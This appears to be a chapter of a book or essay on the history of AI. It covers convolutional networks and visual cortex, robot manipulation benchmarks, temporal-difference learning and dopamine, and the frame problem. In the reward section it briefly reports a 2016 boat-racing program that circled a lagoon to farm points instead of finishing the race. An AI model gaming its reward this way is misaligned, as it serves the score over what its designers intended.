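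The approach that succeeded began with an experiment on cats. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns onto a screen. Spots of light had little effect, but a cell fired vigorously when the edge of a glass slide happened to cast a moving line across the screen.

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel described two main kinds of cell. A simple cell responds to an edge or bar at a particular angle in a particular place. A complex cell also responds to a particular angle, but it keeps responding when the bar shifts a little. They suggested that a complex cell does this by collecting signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in neighbouring places.

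Kunihiko Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) built this arrangement into a computer model. One layer of units detects a small pattern at each position, and the next layer responds if any of several neighbouring detectors does. Further pairs of layers do the same with combinations of patterns, so the model can recognise a simple character even after it has moved. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), Yann LeCun and colleagues used a similar layout but adjusted the weights with the error-reducing rule described in the first section. Their network misread 5% of new handwritten digits.

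Such networks are called convolutional, after the operation in their detecting layers. Take a tiny image in which each number is the brightness of one pixel. It shows a bright block next to a dark area:

```
2  2  2  8  8  8
2  2  2  8  8  8
2  2  2  8  8  8
2  2  2  2  2  2
```

A filter is a smaller grid of weights. This one detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right:

```
-1  0  1
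-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

The computer lays the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine products. The left column contributes −2 − 2 − 2 = −6 and the right column 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, so the result is 0. There is no edge here. One step to the right, the left column still contributes −6, but the right column now covers the bright block and contributes 24, so the result is 18. After visiting every position, the computer has a new grid:

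```
0  18  18  0
0  12  12  0
```

The high numbers mark the edge, and they are lower in the second row because the bright block ends there. In general, for an image *I* and a filter *F*, the result at row *i* and column *j* is

*R*(*i*, *j*) = Σₘ Σₙ *F*(*m*, *n*) · *I*(*i* + *m*, *j* + *n*)

where *m* and *n* run over the rows and columns of the filter, starting from 0.

The next step, pooling, does the job of the complex cells. In its most common form, it keeps only the largest number in each neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood is this whole small result, pooling gives 18. If the edge were one pixel further right, the first row would be 0, 0, 18, 18, and pooling would still give 18.

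The filter needs only nine weights for an image of any size, because the computer uses the same nine at every position. A unit connected separately to every pixel of a 200 × 200 image would need 40,000 weights, and what it learned about edges in one corner would not help it detect edges in another.

### AlexNet

For two decades these networks were useful mainly for small, simple images. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton scaled one up in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network, later called AlexNet, had about 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. Its 1.2 million training photographs, in 1,000 categories, came from ImageNet, a collection that people had labelled by hand.

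In the 2012 ImageNet contest, each program made five guesses per photograph, and an error was counted only if all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, while the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed features, had 26.2%. By 2015 the best networks had reached about 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for Andrej Karpathy, who trained for the task and labelled 1,500 of the photographs himself.

AlexNet's layout draws heavily on neuroscience. Its small local detectors, pooling and hierarchy of layers all go back to Hubel and Wiesel by way of Fukushima. But its weights came from training. When Krizhevsky and his colleagues inspected the filters in the first layer, they found detectors for edges at various angles and for patches of colour. Training had produced something similar to the simple cells in a cat's visual cortex, without anyone building them in. It was much harder to describe what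 the later layers detected.

Some of the design has no clear basis in biology either. A brain has no obvious way to copy a set of weights to every part of the visual field, and researchers dispute whether brains use anything like the rule that trained AlexNet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that the convolutions were dispensable. They cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network developed for language, which matched or beat the best convolutional networks when given enough training images. The discoveries in cats helped people find a design that worked with the data and computers of 2012, but they were not the only route to machine vision.

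### Do the networks explain human vision?

Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues tested how closely such networks resemble the brain in *Performance-Optimized Hierarchical Models Predict Neural Responses in Higher Visual Cortex* (2014). They recorded from macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, while the animals looked at thousands of images. They showed the same images to networks trained only to categorise objects. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of a network's units to the site's responses to some of the images, then used that sum to predict the site's responses to the rest.

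Networks that categorised better also predicted the recordings better. The best one accounted for about half of the variation that any model could have explained, far more than earlier models had. Its last layer best predicted the inferior temporal cortex, and a middle layer best predicted an earlier visual area. Nobody had trained the network's own weights on neural data, so the match is striking evidence for some version of the brain claim. It suggests that any system that must recognise objects under similar constraints will develop similar intermediate steps.

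Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues disputed this conclusion in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). They pointed out that a model can predict responses to photographs for the wrong reason. In photographs, things shaped like elephants nearly always have elephant skin. A network that relies on skin and a brain that relies on shape will therefore respond to the same pictures, and the responses of one will predict those of the other. To find out which feature matters, an experimenter has to vary shape and skin independently.

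In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and standard neural networks on pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly said "cat", while the networks mostly said "elephant". Bowers and colleagues listed many more findings from psychology that the networks failed to reproduce, including how people use the relations between an object's parts.

DiCarlo, Yamins and others replied that these experiments should become more tests for the models, and that no rival theory predicts responses to arbitrary images as well as these models do. Tal Golan and colleagues added that the failure of particular networks does not refute the whole approach, because researchers can change a network's training or layout and test it again. Some evidence supports this. In 2023 a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture in 87% of cases where the two conflicted,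 compared with 96% for people. But the reply also makes the approach hard to refute, because researchers can always try another network.

Networks have since become better at recognizing objects without becoming better at predicting brain activity. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks with recordings from monkeys. The match improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to roughly 70%, then got worse as accuracy rose further. At that peak, the best explained about half the variation in the recordings. EVA-02, a 2023 network that beats people at the task, matched the recordings no better than a small network from 2019.

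Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these with the parts that influenced the networks' decisions. Here too, the most accurate networks had become less similar to people. Some relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. The team partly reversed the trend by training networks to use the regions people had marked, which made them match both human judgements and monkey recordings more closely. This supports Golan's point about changing the training. It also means that researchers now have to aim for a resemblance to the brain, because better performance no longer produces it.

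Machines have reached human accuracy at naming objects in photographs, though people use their eyes for much more than that. Part of the method came from studying brains, so vision supports the argument from history better than chess does, but those studies provided a layout, not a procedure for recognising a cup.

People can explain what a convolution is and how training works, but they only partly understand the features a network learns. Christian Szegedy and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). They found that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a network give the wrong answer, which nobody had predicted from the network's design.

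The last of the four questions is whether the method carried over to other problems, and the convolutional networks developed for vision did so unusually well. AlphaZero uses one, and researchers have applied similar networks to speech and medical scans.

### Moravec's paradox

To put a mug away, a robot has to handle it as well as recognise it. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox.

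His explanation, which he repeated in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), is evolutionary. Animals that could not find food or escape predators died, so hundreds of millions of years of selection have made brains extremely good at recognition and navigation. Arithmetic was irrelevant to survival, so people do it slowly and awkwardly. That makes it look difficult, although a computer needs very little machinery to do it.

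This fits calculation and chess, but it does not predict the order of events very well. Vision evolved long before language, yet machines named objects in photographs years before they could hold a conversation. The supply of examples may matter more. The internet contains enormous numbers of pictures and sentences, but hardly any records of the forces in a hand turning a key. People also cannot explain how they handle objects. Newell and Simon could ask a student to think aloud about logic, but thinking aloud while tying a shoelace reveals very little about how the fingers do it.

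Moravec expected faster computers to solve the problem. He extrapolated from the retina to estimate that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions per second, and he forecast that robots would vacuum, dust and take out the rubbish by 2010. He also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skills once computers were powerful enough to match the brain. A single high-end AI chip now performs more than 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, although operations and instructions are only roughly comparable.

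### What robots can do with unfamiliar objects

Most recent attempts to build a general-purpose robot use one trained network, called a policy. It takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", outputs the next short stretch of movement, and repeats this until the task ends. Many policies start from a network trained on pictures and text. Researchers then train it on recordings of people steering robots, and the learning rule adjusts the weights so that the policy's movements match the recorded ones.

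*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested ten policies on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. The best, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 12.8% of its 180 trials. It stacked bowls in six trials out of ten and stood bottles upright in five, but it never plugged in a charger, hung up mugs or put the cap on a pen. People steering the same robots by remote control succeeded every time. The arms and grippers are therefore good enough for these tasks, but the policies can't control them well enough.

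In the simulated half of *RoboDojo*, policies that had failed to line up a key often went on to make the inserting motion anyway. Successful demonstrations include few examples of recovering from a mistake, so a policy trained to imitate them can slip once and end up in situations its training did not cover. Changes of scene also cause failures. When Chen and colleagues varied the lighting, background and clutter, the score of the policy with the best overall results fell from 22 out of 100 to 1.6.

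Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Physical Intelligence had reported 94% success for π0.5 in its own tests, which used different tasks under unfamiliar conditions. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) set up another test with real robots in *RoboChallenge*. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers' policy scored 45% on that test across 30 tasks. A version of a policy called DM0 scored 37% on the same test, but DM0 completed none of its real-robot trials in *RoboDojo*.

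Picking up an object is now often the easy part of handling it. In *ManipScope* (2026), five policies grasped an unfamiliar mallet in 79 to 95 of 100 trials. When they had to place a box of tea in a skillet, three never succeeded and the best succeeded 26 times. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested general policies, without extra training, on tasks that require some judgement about how to handle an object, and none exceeded 30% on any task.

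Chores also require many actions in sequence. If a robot completes each step 95% of the time and cannot correct its errors, it finishes a ten-step chore with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 80% per step, the figure is about 11%. RoboCasa365, a set of household tasks in simulated kitchens, shows a similar decline. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) includes a re-test by the benchmark's maintainers, in which the system moved an object from the sink to the counter in 97% of episodes but never succeeded in getting toasted bread. Its success rate over all 50 tasks was 23.6%. *CheckVLA* (2026) gives a self-reported success rate of 36.1% for another system.

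General-purpose AI models have the same weakness. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable in 45. In a separate test of sitting down, Astra found the target in six episodes and in five of them got within 20 centimetres and made a sitting movement, but it never sat down successfully.

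These figures could soon be out of date. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), programs that controlled a simulated robot improved after a period of exploration. On new layouts, their success rate rose from 0% to 86% for stacking bowls and from 9% to 82% for fastening screws. It reached only 18% for inserting a key and stayed at 0% for storing a laptop and headphones.

Evidence from real homes is much thinner. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts that when the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day in October 2025 with Neo, a household humanoid from the company 1X, a person in a headset controlled the robot throughout. The demonstration took place at 1X's headquarters. The robot company Figure has since claimed that its humanoids completed 56% of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these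 are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed. Even if they are right, a robot that fails at nearly half its chores needs someone to watch it.

Moravec's test has therefore given some evidence against his view. Fast hardware alone did not produce a competent household robot, though he may also have underestimated the computing power needed to match a brain. The results do not show that brains have some ability computers lack, because robots keep improving, mostly through better training.

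The answers are therefore weaker for handling objects than for seeing. Robots can handle only some objects and do only short tasks, mostly in laboratories and simulations. Researchers train the policies to copy what people do when they steer a robot, without working out how people control their hands. They can state the learning rule, but when a robot drops a cup, they usually cannot identify which step in the learned program went wrong. They often can with an ordinary factory robot, because engineers specified its movements, but that robot works only where the parts arrive as expected. The training method works across tasks and even types of robot, but the skill it produces can fail when the lighting changes.

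## Learning from reward: temporal-difference learning and dopamine

A robot that learns from recordings needs a person to demonstrate the movements, but animals can also learn without a demonstration. A rat that finds food behind one door goes back to that door, and a dog that hears a bell before every meal starts to drool at the bell. In the 1980s researchers wrote down a short algorithm for this kind of learning, and in the 1990s recordings from monkeys suggested that brains use something very similar. This is probably the best example in the history of AI of an algorithm that also turned up in the brain, although neuroscientists now dispute whether the brain really uses it.

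### From conditioning to an algorithm

When rats have learned that a light regularly comes before food, and an experimenter starts to sound a tone together with the light, the rats learn hardly anything about the tone, even though food still follows. Leon Kamin described this effect, known as blocking, in the late 1960s. It is hard to explain if animals simply associate things that occur together, because the tone and the food occurred together many times.

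Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that animals learn only when the outcome surprises them. In a simplified form of their rule, the strength *V* of each cue changes after a trial by

Δ*V* = *α* · (*R* − Σ*V*)

Here *R* is the size of the reward, Σ*V* is the combined strength of all the cues present, and *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the light already has a strength of 1 and the reward is 1, the difference is zero and the tone gains no strength.

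This rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it cannot explain how an animal knows when in the trial to expect the food. Nor can it explain why a light can become attractive when it comes before a tone the animal associates with food, but never before food itself. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto solved both problems in the 1980s with temporal-difference (TD) learning, which corrects each prediction using the next one. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on Saturday and raises it to 60% a day later, the first figure was probably too low, and the forecaster can correct it without waiting for Saturday.

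The algorithm divides experience into states, such as "the light is on", and estimates a value *V* for each. The value of a state is the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each time the animal moves from one state to the next, the algorithm computes a prediction error:

*δ* = *r* + *γ* · *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

- *s* is the state the animal is leaving, and *V*(*s*) is its estimated value.
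- *r* is the reward the animal receives on the way to the next state.
- *s*′ is the next state, and *V*(*s*′) is its estimated value.
- *γ* (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

The algorithm then adds *α* · *δ* to *V*(*s*).

In a simple example, each trial has a cue, a wait and a reward of 1. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (*γ* = 1), and all values start at 0. In the first trial, moving from the cue to the wait produces an error of 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the cue's value stays at 0. The reward then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the wait's value to 0.5. In the second trial, moving from the cue to the wait produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the wait now has a value of 0.5, and the cue's value rises to 0.25. The reward then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the wait's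 value to 0.75.

An error also occurs when the cue appears. The animal cannot predict when the next cue will come, so the value of the time before it stays at about 0, and the error equals the value the cue has acquired so far in learning.

| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the wait begins | Error at the reward | Value of the cue afterwards | Value of the wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
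| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Over the trials, the error moves from the reward to the cue. If the experimenter withholds the reward after the eleventh trial, the error when the reward usually arrives is 0 − 1 = −1.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

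Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain release over wide areas. Wolfram Schultz and his co-workers recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared these recordings with the TD error.

Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. These patterns match the first and last rows of the table. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped below normal when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing happened in between, so the brain must have kept track of the time. When the juice came half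 a second early or late, the neurons responded to it again. Puffs of air and drops of salt water did not produce such bursts.

The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto had based their algorithm on how animals behave, not on recordings of dopamine. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used a version of the blocking experiment to test whether the dopamine signal contributes to learning. They activated rats' dopamine neurons with laser light when an expected reward arrived and the prediction error should have been zero. The rats then learned about the added cue, which they would otherwise have ignored.

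*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers stimulated neurons in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The dopamine neurons responded roughly to the change in stimulation, with the current level counting slightly less than the previous one. This is the subtraction *γ* · *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*).

### Optimistic and far-sighted neurons

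In the original theory, all dopamine neurons broadcast the same error. In *A Distributional Code for Value in Dopamine-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that some neurons adjust their prediction more after good surprises, and others after bad ones. Suppose a cue brings either 10 drops of juice or none, with equal probability. A neuron that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles on a prediction of 7.5, where its upward and downward adjustments balance, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5 − 0. A neuron that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles on 2.5. If the cue always brings 5 drops, both settle on 5. Together the neurons can distinguish a gamble from a certain reward with the same average, which a single prediction cannot do.

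Dabney and colleagues tested this on existing recordings from mice that had received rewards of seven sizes at random. The neurons differed in how large a reward had to be before they fired more than usual. Those that needed a larger reward also reacted more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. From the neurons' responses, the team approximately reconstructed the range of rewards the mice had received. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex.

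Neurons also seem to differ in their discount factors. With a factor of 0.5 per second, one drop of water after one second and four drops after three seconds are both worth 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and about 2.9. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) reports such differences in mice. In one task, cues announced water after delays of between 0.6 and about 9 seconds, and in the other, the mice travelled along a virtual track towards a reward. Some neurons responded mainly to rewards that were close, while others also responded to distant ones. Neurons with higher discount factors in one task tended to have higher ones in the other. Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department quotes Masset as saying that researchers used to take this variability for noise.

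In the same issue of *Nature*, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) combined the two ideas. The researchers found that mouse dopamine neurons differ in how they respond to both the size and the delay of a reward. They could estimate how much reward would come, and when, from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' activity after a cue.

A theory that gives every neuron its own learning rates and discount factor can fit a great deal of data. The agreement between Masset's two tasks is therefore the most convincing of these results, because a fit that came only from this flexibility would not predict a neuron's behaviour in another task.

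### Looking back from the reward

In 2022 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, argued that dopamine does not signal a TD error at all. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) presented an alternative in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. An animal that gets food can look back and check what came before it, which takes less effort than predicting the consequences of every sight and sound. Their algorithm, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), learns how often a cue preceded the reward and converts this into a prediction with Bayes' rule:

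*P*(reward | cue) = *P*(cue | reward) · *P*(reward) / *P*(cue)

If 10 out of 100 cues lead to a reward and no reward comes without a cue, the backward probability is 1 and the prediction is 1 × 10/100, or 10%. In this theory, dopamine signals an event whose cause is worth learning.

Jeong and her colleagues ran eleven tests on which the two theories disagree. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under TD, the first drops should cause the largest dopamine response, because the mice do not expect them, and later responses should shrink a little. Under ANCCR, the response should grow, and it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth was not due to their developing a taste for sugar.

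Other tests examined how the error moves. In the table above, it moves back through the wait to the cue. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported such a gradual shift in mice earlier in 2022, but Jeong and colleagues did not find one. They also suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. The TD model predicted that the mice would learn nothing, but all of them learned.

They concede that these results count only against TD learning with the usual assumptions about states. An animal might divide its experience into states differently, and a modeler with enough freedom to choose the states could make a TD model fit almost anything.

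Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) defended TD learning with a different choice of states in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught 30 mice that an odour was followed by water three times out of four. Some mice then got extra water without warning, and others got the same amount after a second odour. Extra water without warning greatly reduced both the licking and the dopamine response to the first odour. Extra water after the second odour left the licking unchanged and reduced the dopamine response much less. ANCCR has trouble explaining this difference, because the first odour preceded only half of the rewards in both groups.

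The TD error explains the difference. If free water may arrive at any moment, the time before the odour already has a high value, so the odour raises that value by less. But the model matched the data only after the team gave the interval between trials two states, one for early in the wait and one for shortly before the next trial. A model without states for the interval failed, and so did one with a perfect clock. The dopamine comparison also used only thirteen mice. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, nevertheless said that the results reaffirmed the TD account.

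The San Francisco group has since published two further challenges. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. The mice needed 94 trials on average to learn this when trials were a minute apart and 8.8 when they were ten minutes apart, so the total training time was about the same. In the usual TD models, each pairing of tone and reward teaches a similar amount however far apart the pairings are. The versions the team tried could not reproduce the result, while ANCCR predicts it. But with an hour between trials, the mice needed 3.6 trials, not the 1.3 expected if learning per trial increased in strict proportion to the time between trials.

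The other challenge is about unlearning. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, trained mice to expect sugar after either of two tones. They then stopped rewarding the first tone. Mice that heard only this tone during this phase quickly learned to expect sugar again once the rewards returned. Other mice still got sugar after the second tone, and they took about as long to relearn the first tone as they had taken to learn it. ANCCR explains this, because every reward that comes without the first tone weakens the backward association. Suppressing dopamine at those rewards preserved the memory. Several models based on prediction errors failed to reproduce the pattern, including the kind of neural network that Qian and colleagues had used.

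Neither theory explains all the results so far. The spacing results seem hard to reconcile with standard TD models, but other laboratories still have to repeat them, and ANCCR has not accounted for the two-odour experiment. In both theories, dopamine helps animals learn what leads to reward, and ANCCR also uses prediction errors, although these concern how often events occur. Other experiments suggest that dopamine does more than either theory describes. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) found that rats needed dopamine activity even to learn about a cue that came after the reward, and concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal and not a measure of value.

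The brain claim is therefore only partly established here. Researchers have found a signal that closely resembles a term in an algorithm and have changed what animals learn by manipulating it, but they do not agree on the exact rule.

### What the algorithm leaves out

TD learning assigns values to states, but it does not determine what the states are. In the example above, a person decided that the trial consists of a cue and a wait. Schultz and colleagues assumed that the monkey's brain has a separate signal for each moment after the light, and admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might produce such signals. Almost thirty years later, Qian and colleagues still described the way brains learn such states as poorly understood. But they showed that a small network trained only on the TD error can develop states like the ones they had designed by hand, which suggests one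 way brains might learn states for simple tasks.

Some experiments indicate which parts of the brain help an animal identify the situation it is in. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in rats with damage to the hippocampus, prediction errors no longer properly reflected which phase of a task the rats were in. Researchers can use this result to decide where to look for the procedure the brain uses, but it doesn't show what that procedure is. The problem is much harder outside the laboratory. Someone whose friend has stopped replying to messages has to decide whether the friend is busy, ill or offended before any past experience of rewards becomes useful.

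The algorithm also takes the reward *r* as given. Evolution has made sugar rewarding to mice, but how rewarding it is depends on the mouse's condition. Schultz and colleagues pointed out that an animal with only one overall signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) suggests solving this with a model that learns separate values for food and water and weights them by the animal's current needs. Someone still has to list those needs, and nobody has a comparable list that would explain why a person spends five years writing a novel.

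Engineers have to choose the reward themselves, and they can choose badly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it scored higher than human players without finishing the race.

Finally, the simplest form of TD learning needs a lot of experience, because each trial passes value back by only one state. If the example had twenty waiting states instead of one, the value of the cue would still be 0 after twenty trials. Sutton's work includes a remedy, which keeps a fading record of recent states and updates them all at once. But the program still has to come across a reward before it can learn from it, and it can't tell from a single number which of many actions was right.

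In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind combined a form of TD learning with a convolutional network and trained it on 49 Atari video games. The program reached at least three quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It had about 38 days of playing time for each game, while the tester had practised for about two hours. It scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a room full of dangers and fetch a key before scoring any points. More recent programs need far less experience. EfficientZero, from 2021, beat the average human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It also learned to predict how the game would respond to its actions and searched through these predictions, so the improvement came largely from methods that are not part of the TD rule.

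### A rule that people can state

Machines that learn from reward have become extremely good at some games. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached the level of the best human backgammon players after playing about 1.5 million games against itself. But such machines do not yet learn as quickly and flexibly as animals do in unfamiliar surroundings.

The method came partly from the study of minds, mostly those of animals. Rescorla and Wagner supplied the idea of learning from surprise, and Sutton and Barto wanted to explain conditioning as well as build learning machines. They also drew on mathematics and engineering. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program had already adjusted its evaluation of a position to agree with its evaluation of later positions. AI researchers developed the distributional version to improve their programs, and then looked for it in the brain. According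 to AlphaGalileo's *An algorithm reveals how our brain is motivated*, the work on multiple time scales also began with a purely mathematical algorithm, which researchers then applied to recordings from animals.

People can state the TD rule in one line, prove that it finds the correct values under certain conditions, and calculate by hand what it will do in a simple task. This meets the understanding claim's standard better than anything in machine vision does. But understanding the learning rule does not always extend to understanding the program it learns. In a task with two states, that program is a list of two numbers that anyone can read, but in the Atari player it is a trained network, as hard to interpret as the others.

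The rule has also carried over unusually well from conditioning to backgammon, video games and the control of machines. (AlphaZero learns from reward too, but from the final result of each game, and developers train language models with other kinds of reward.) The rule can transfer because it contains nothing about any particular task. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver was general in the same sense, but a person had to describe every puzzle to it. With TD learning, a network can now learn much of that description from experience, though a person still chooses the reward.

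## Common-sense knowledge: the attempt to write it down

A program that learns from reward starts with no knowledge of the world, whereas an adult entering a stranger's kitchen already knows that cups hold liquid and that the hob may be hot. Early AI programs lacked this everyday knowledge, even when they were expert at something else. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections about as well as specialists did. But John McCarthy pointed out in 1983 that if a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the treatment ended.

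People use common-sense knowledge constantly without noticing. Davis and Marcus (2015) ask whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. People can answer both questions, though hardly anyone has read the answers anywhere.

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) discusses a longer inference. From the sentences "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," readers conclude that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To draw the same conclusion, a program needs to know that people must be alive and aware of an event to react to it, and that news of famous people spreads, especially to their old enemies. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to hear about it.

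Since the earliest days of AI, researchers have tried to give programs common-sense knowledge by writing it down as statements in logic, from which the programs could deduce the rest (Davis, 2017, *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*).

### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this plan, which they called the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules:

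1. After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
2. After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Someone has to add two more statements, called frame axioms: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting it doesn't change its position.

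Two extra statements are no great burden, but the number grows with the product of actions and properties. If each action changes exactly one property, it leaves all the others alone, and each of those needs its own axiom:

| Actions | Properties | Pairs of action and property | Frame axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 190 |
| 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 49,900 |

People seem to manage with one rule of thumb, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because adding a statement to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. If a program using classical logic has inferred that a blue object is still blue after being moved, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when given the fact that someone moved the object into a pot of red paint.

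In the 1980s researchers therefore developed logics in which a program can withdraw conclusions. Their first attempts ran into what became known as the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. A program that assumes only that as little as possible changes cannot choose between two outcomes. Either the gun stays loaded and the victim dies, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Once the gun has been loaded, each outcome involves one change, either the victim's death or the gun's unloading.

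Later methods avoided this by tying every change to a cause. Raymond Reiter's version, from 1991, needs only one axiom for each property, which lists everything that can affect it. For example, an object is blue after an action if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. With 500 properties, 500 axioms replace the 49,900. Whoever writes them has to think of every cause, but no longer has to list what each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the frame problem in this technical sense as "more-or-less solved".

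### Deciding what is relevant

Philosophers used the name for a wider problem. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard has to update its beliefs. The cup has moved, and so has any spoon in it, but the teapot is where it was and the date is the same. A robot with millions of beliefs cannot check them all each time it moves its arm, so it should check only the relevant ones, and which ones are relevant depends on what it is doing. If it is making tea, it needs to register that it can now fill the cup, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it needs to register the bare patch of shelf.

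The philosopher Jerry Fodor had done much to defend the idea that thinking is computation, but in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he argued that psychologists had no prospect of explaining how people decide what to believe. He compared forming a belief with testing a scientific theory, where a fact from any field may turn out to matter. Nobody can rule out in advance that the price of tin bears on a question in botany. A program that considers every fact will never finish, and one that considers only a fixed selection will sometimes miss a fact it needs. Fodor called this Hamlet's problem, "when to stop thinking". He thought psychologists could still explain perception and grammar as computation, because these draw on limited information.

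A computer's ability to search everything it has stored very quickly does not answer Fodor, because someone has to type in the keywords, as with an internet search engine, and he asked how a mind comes up with them. A better reply is that people often miss relevant facts themselves, so a program does not need a perfect method either. Fodor answered that even a rough method has to draw the line somewhere, and that nobody had explained where people draw it. He was right about that, and it is a serious gap for the understanding claim. Such a method may still exist, though, and a machine might be able to acquire one by training.

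Researchers have solved the logical problem, which they could state exactly, but have no comparable solution to the relevance problem. A program can use the axiom for colour to work out what happens to a cup's colour, but not to decide whether the colour is worth considering.

### Cyc

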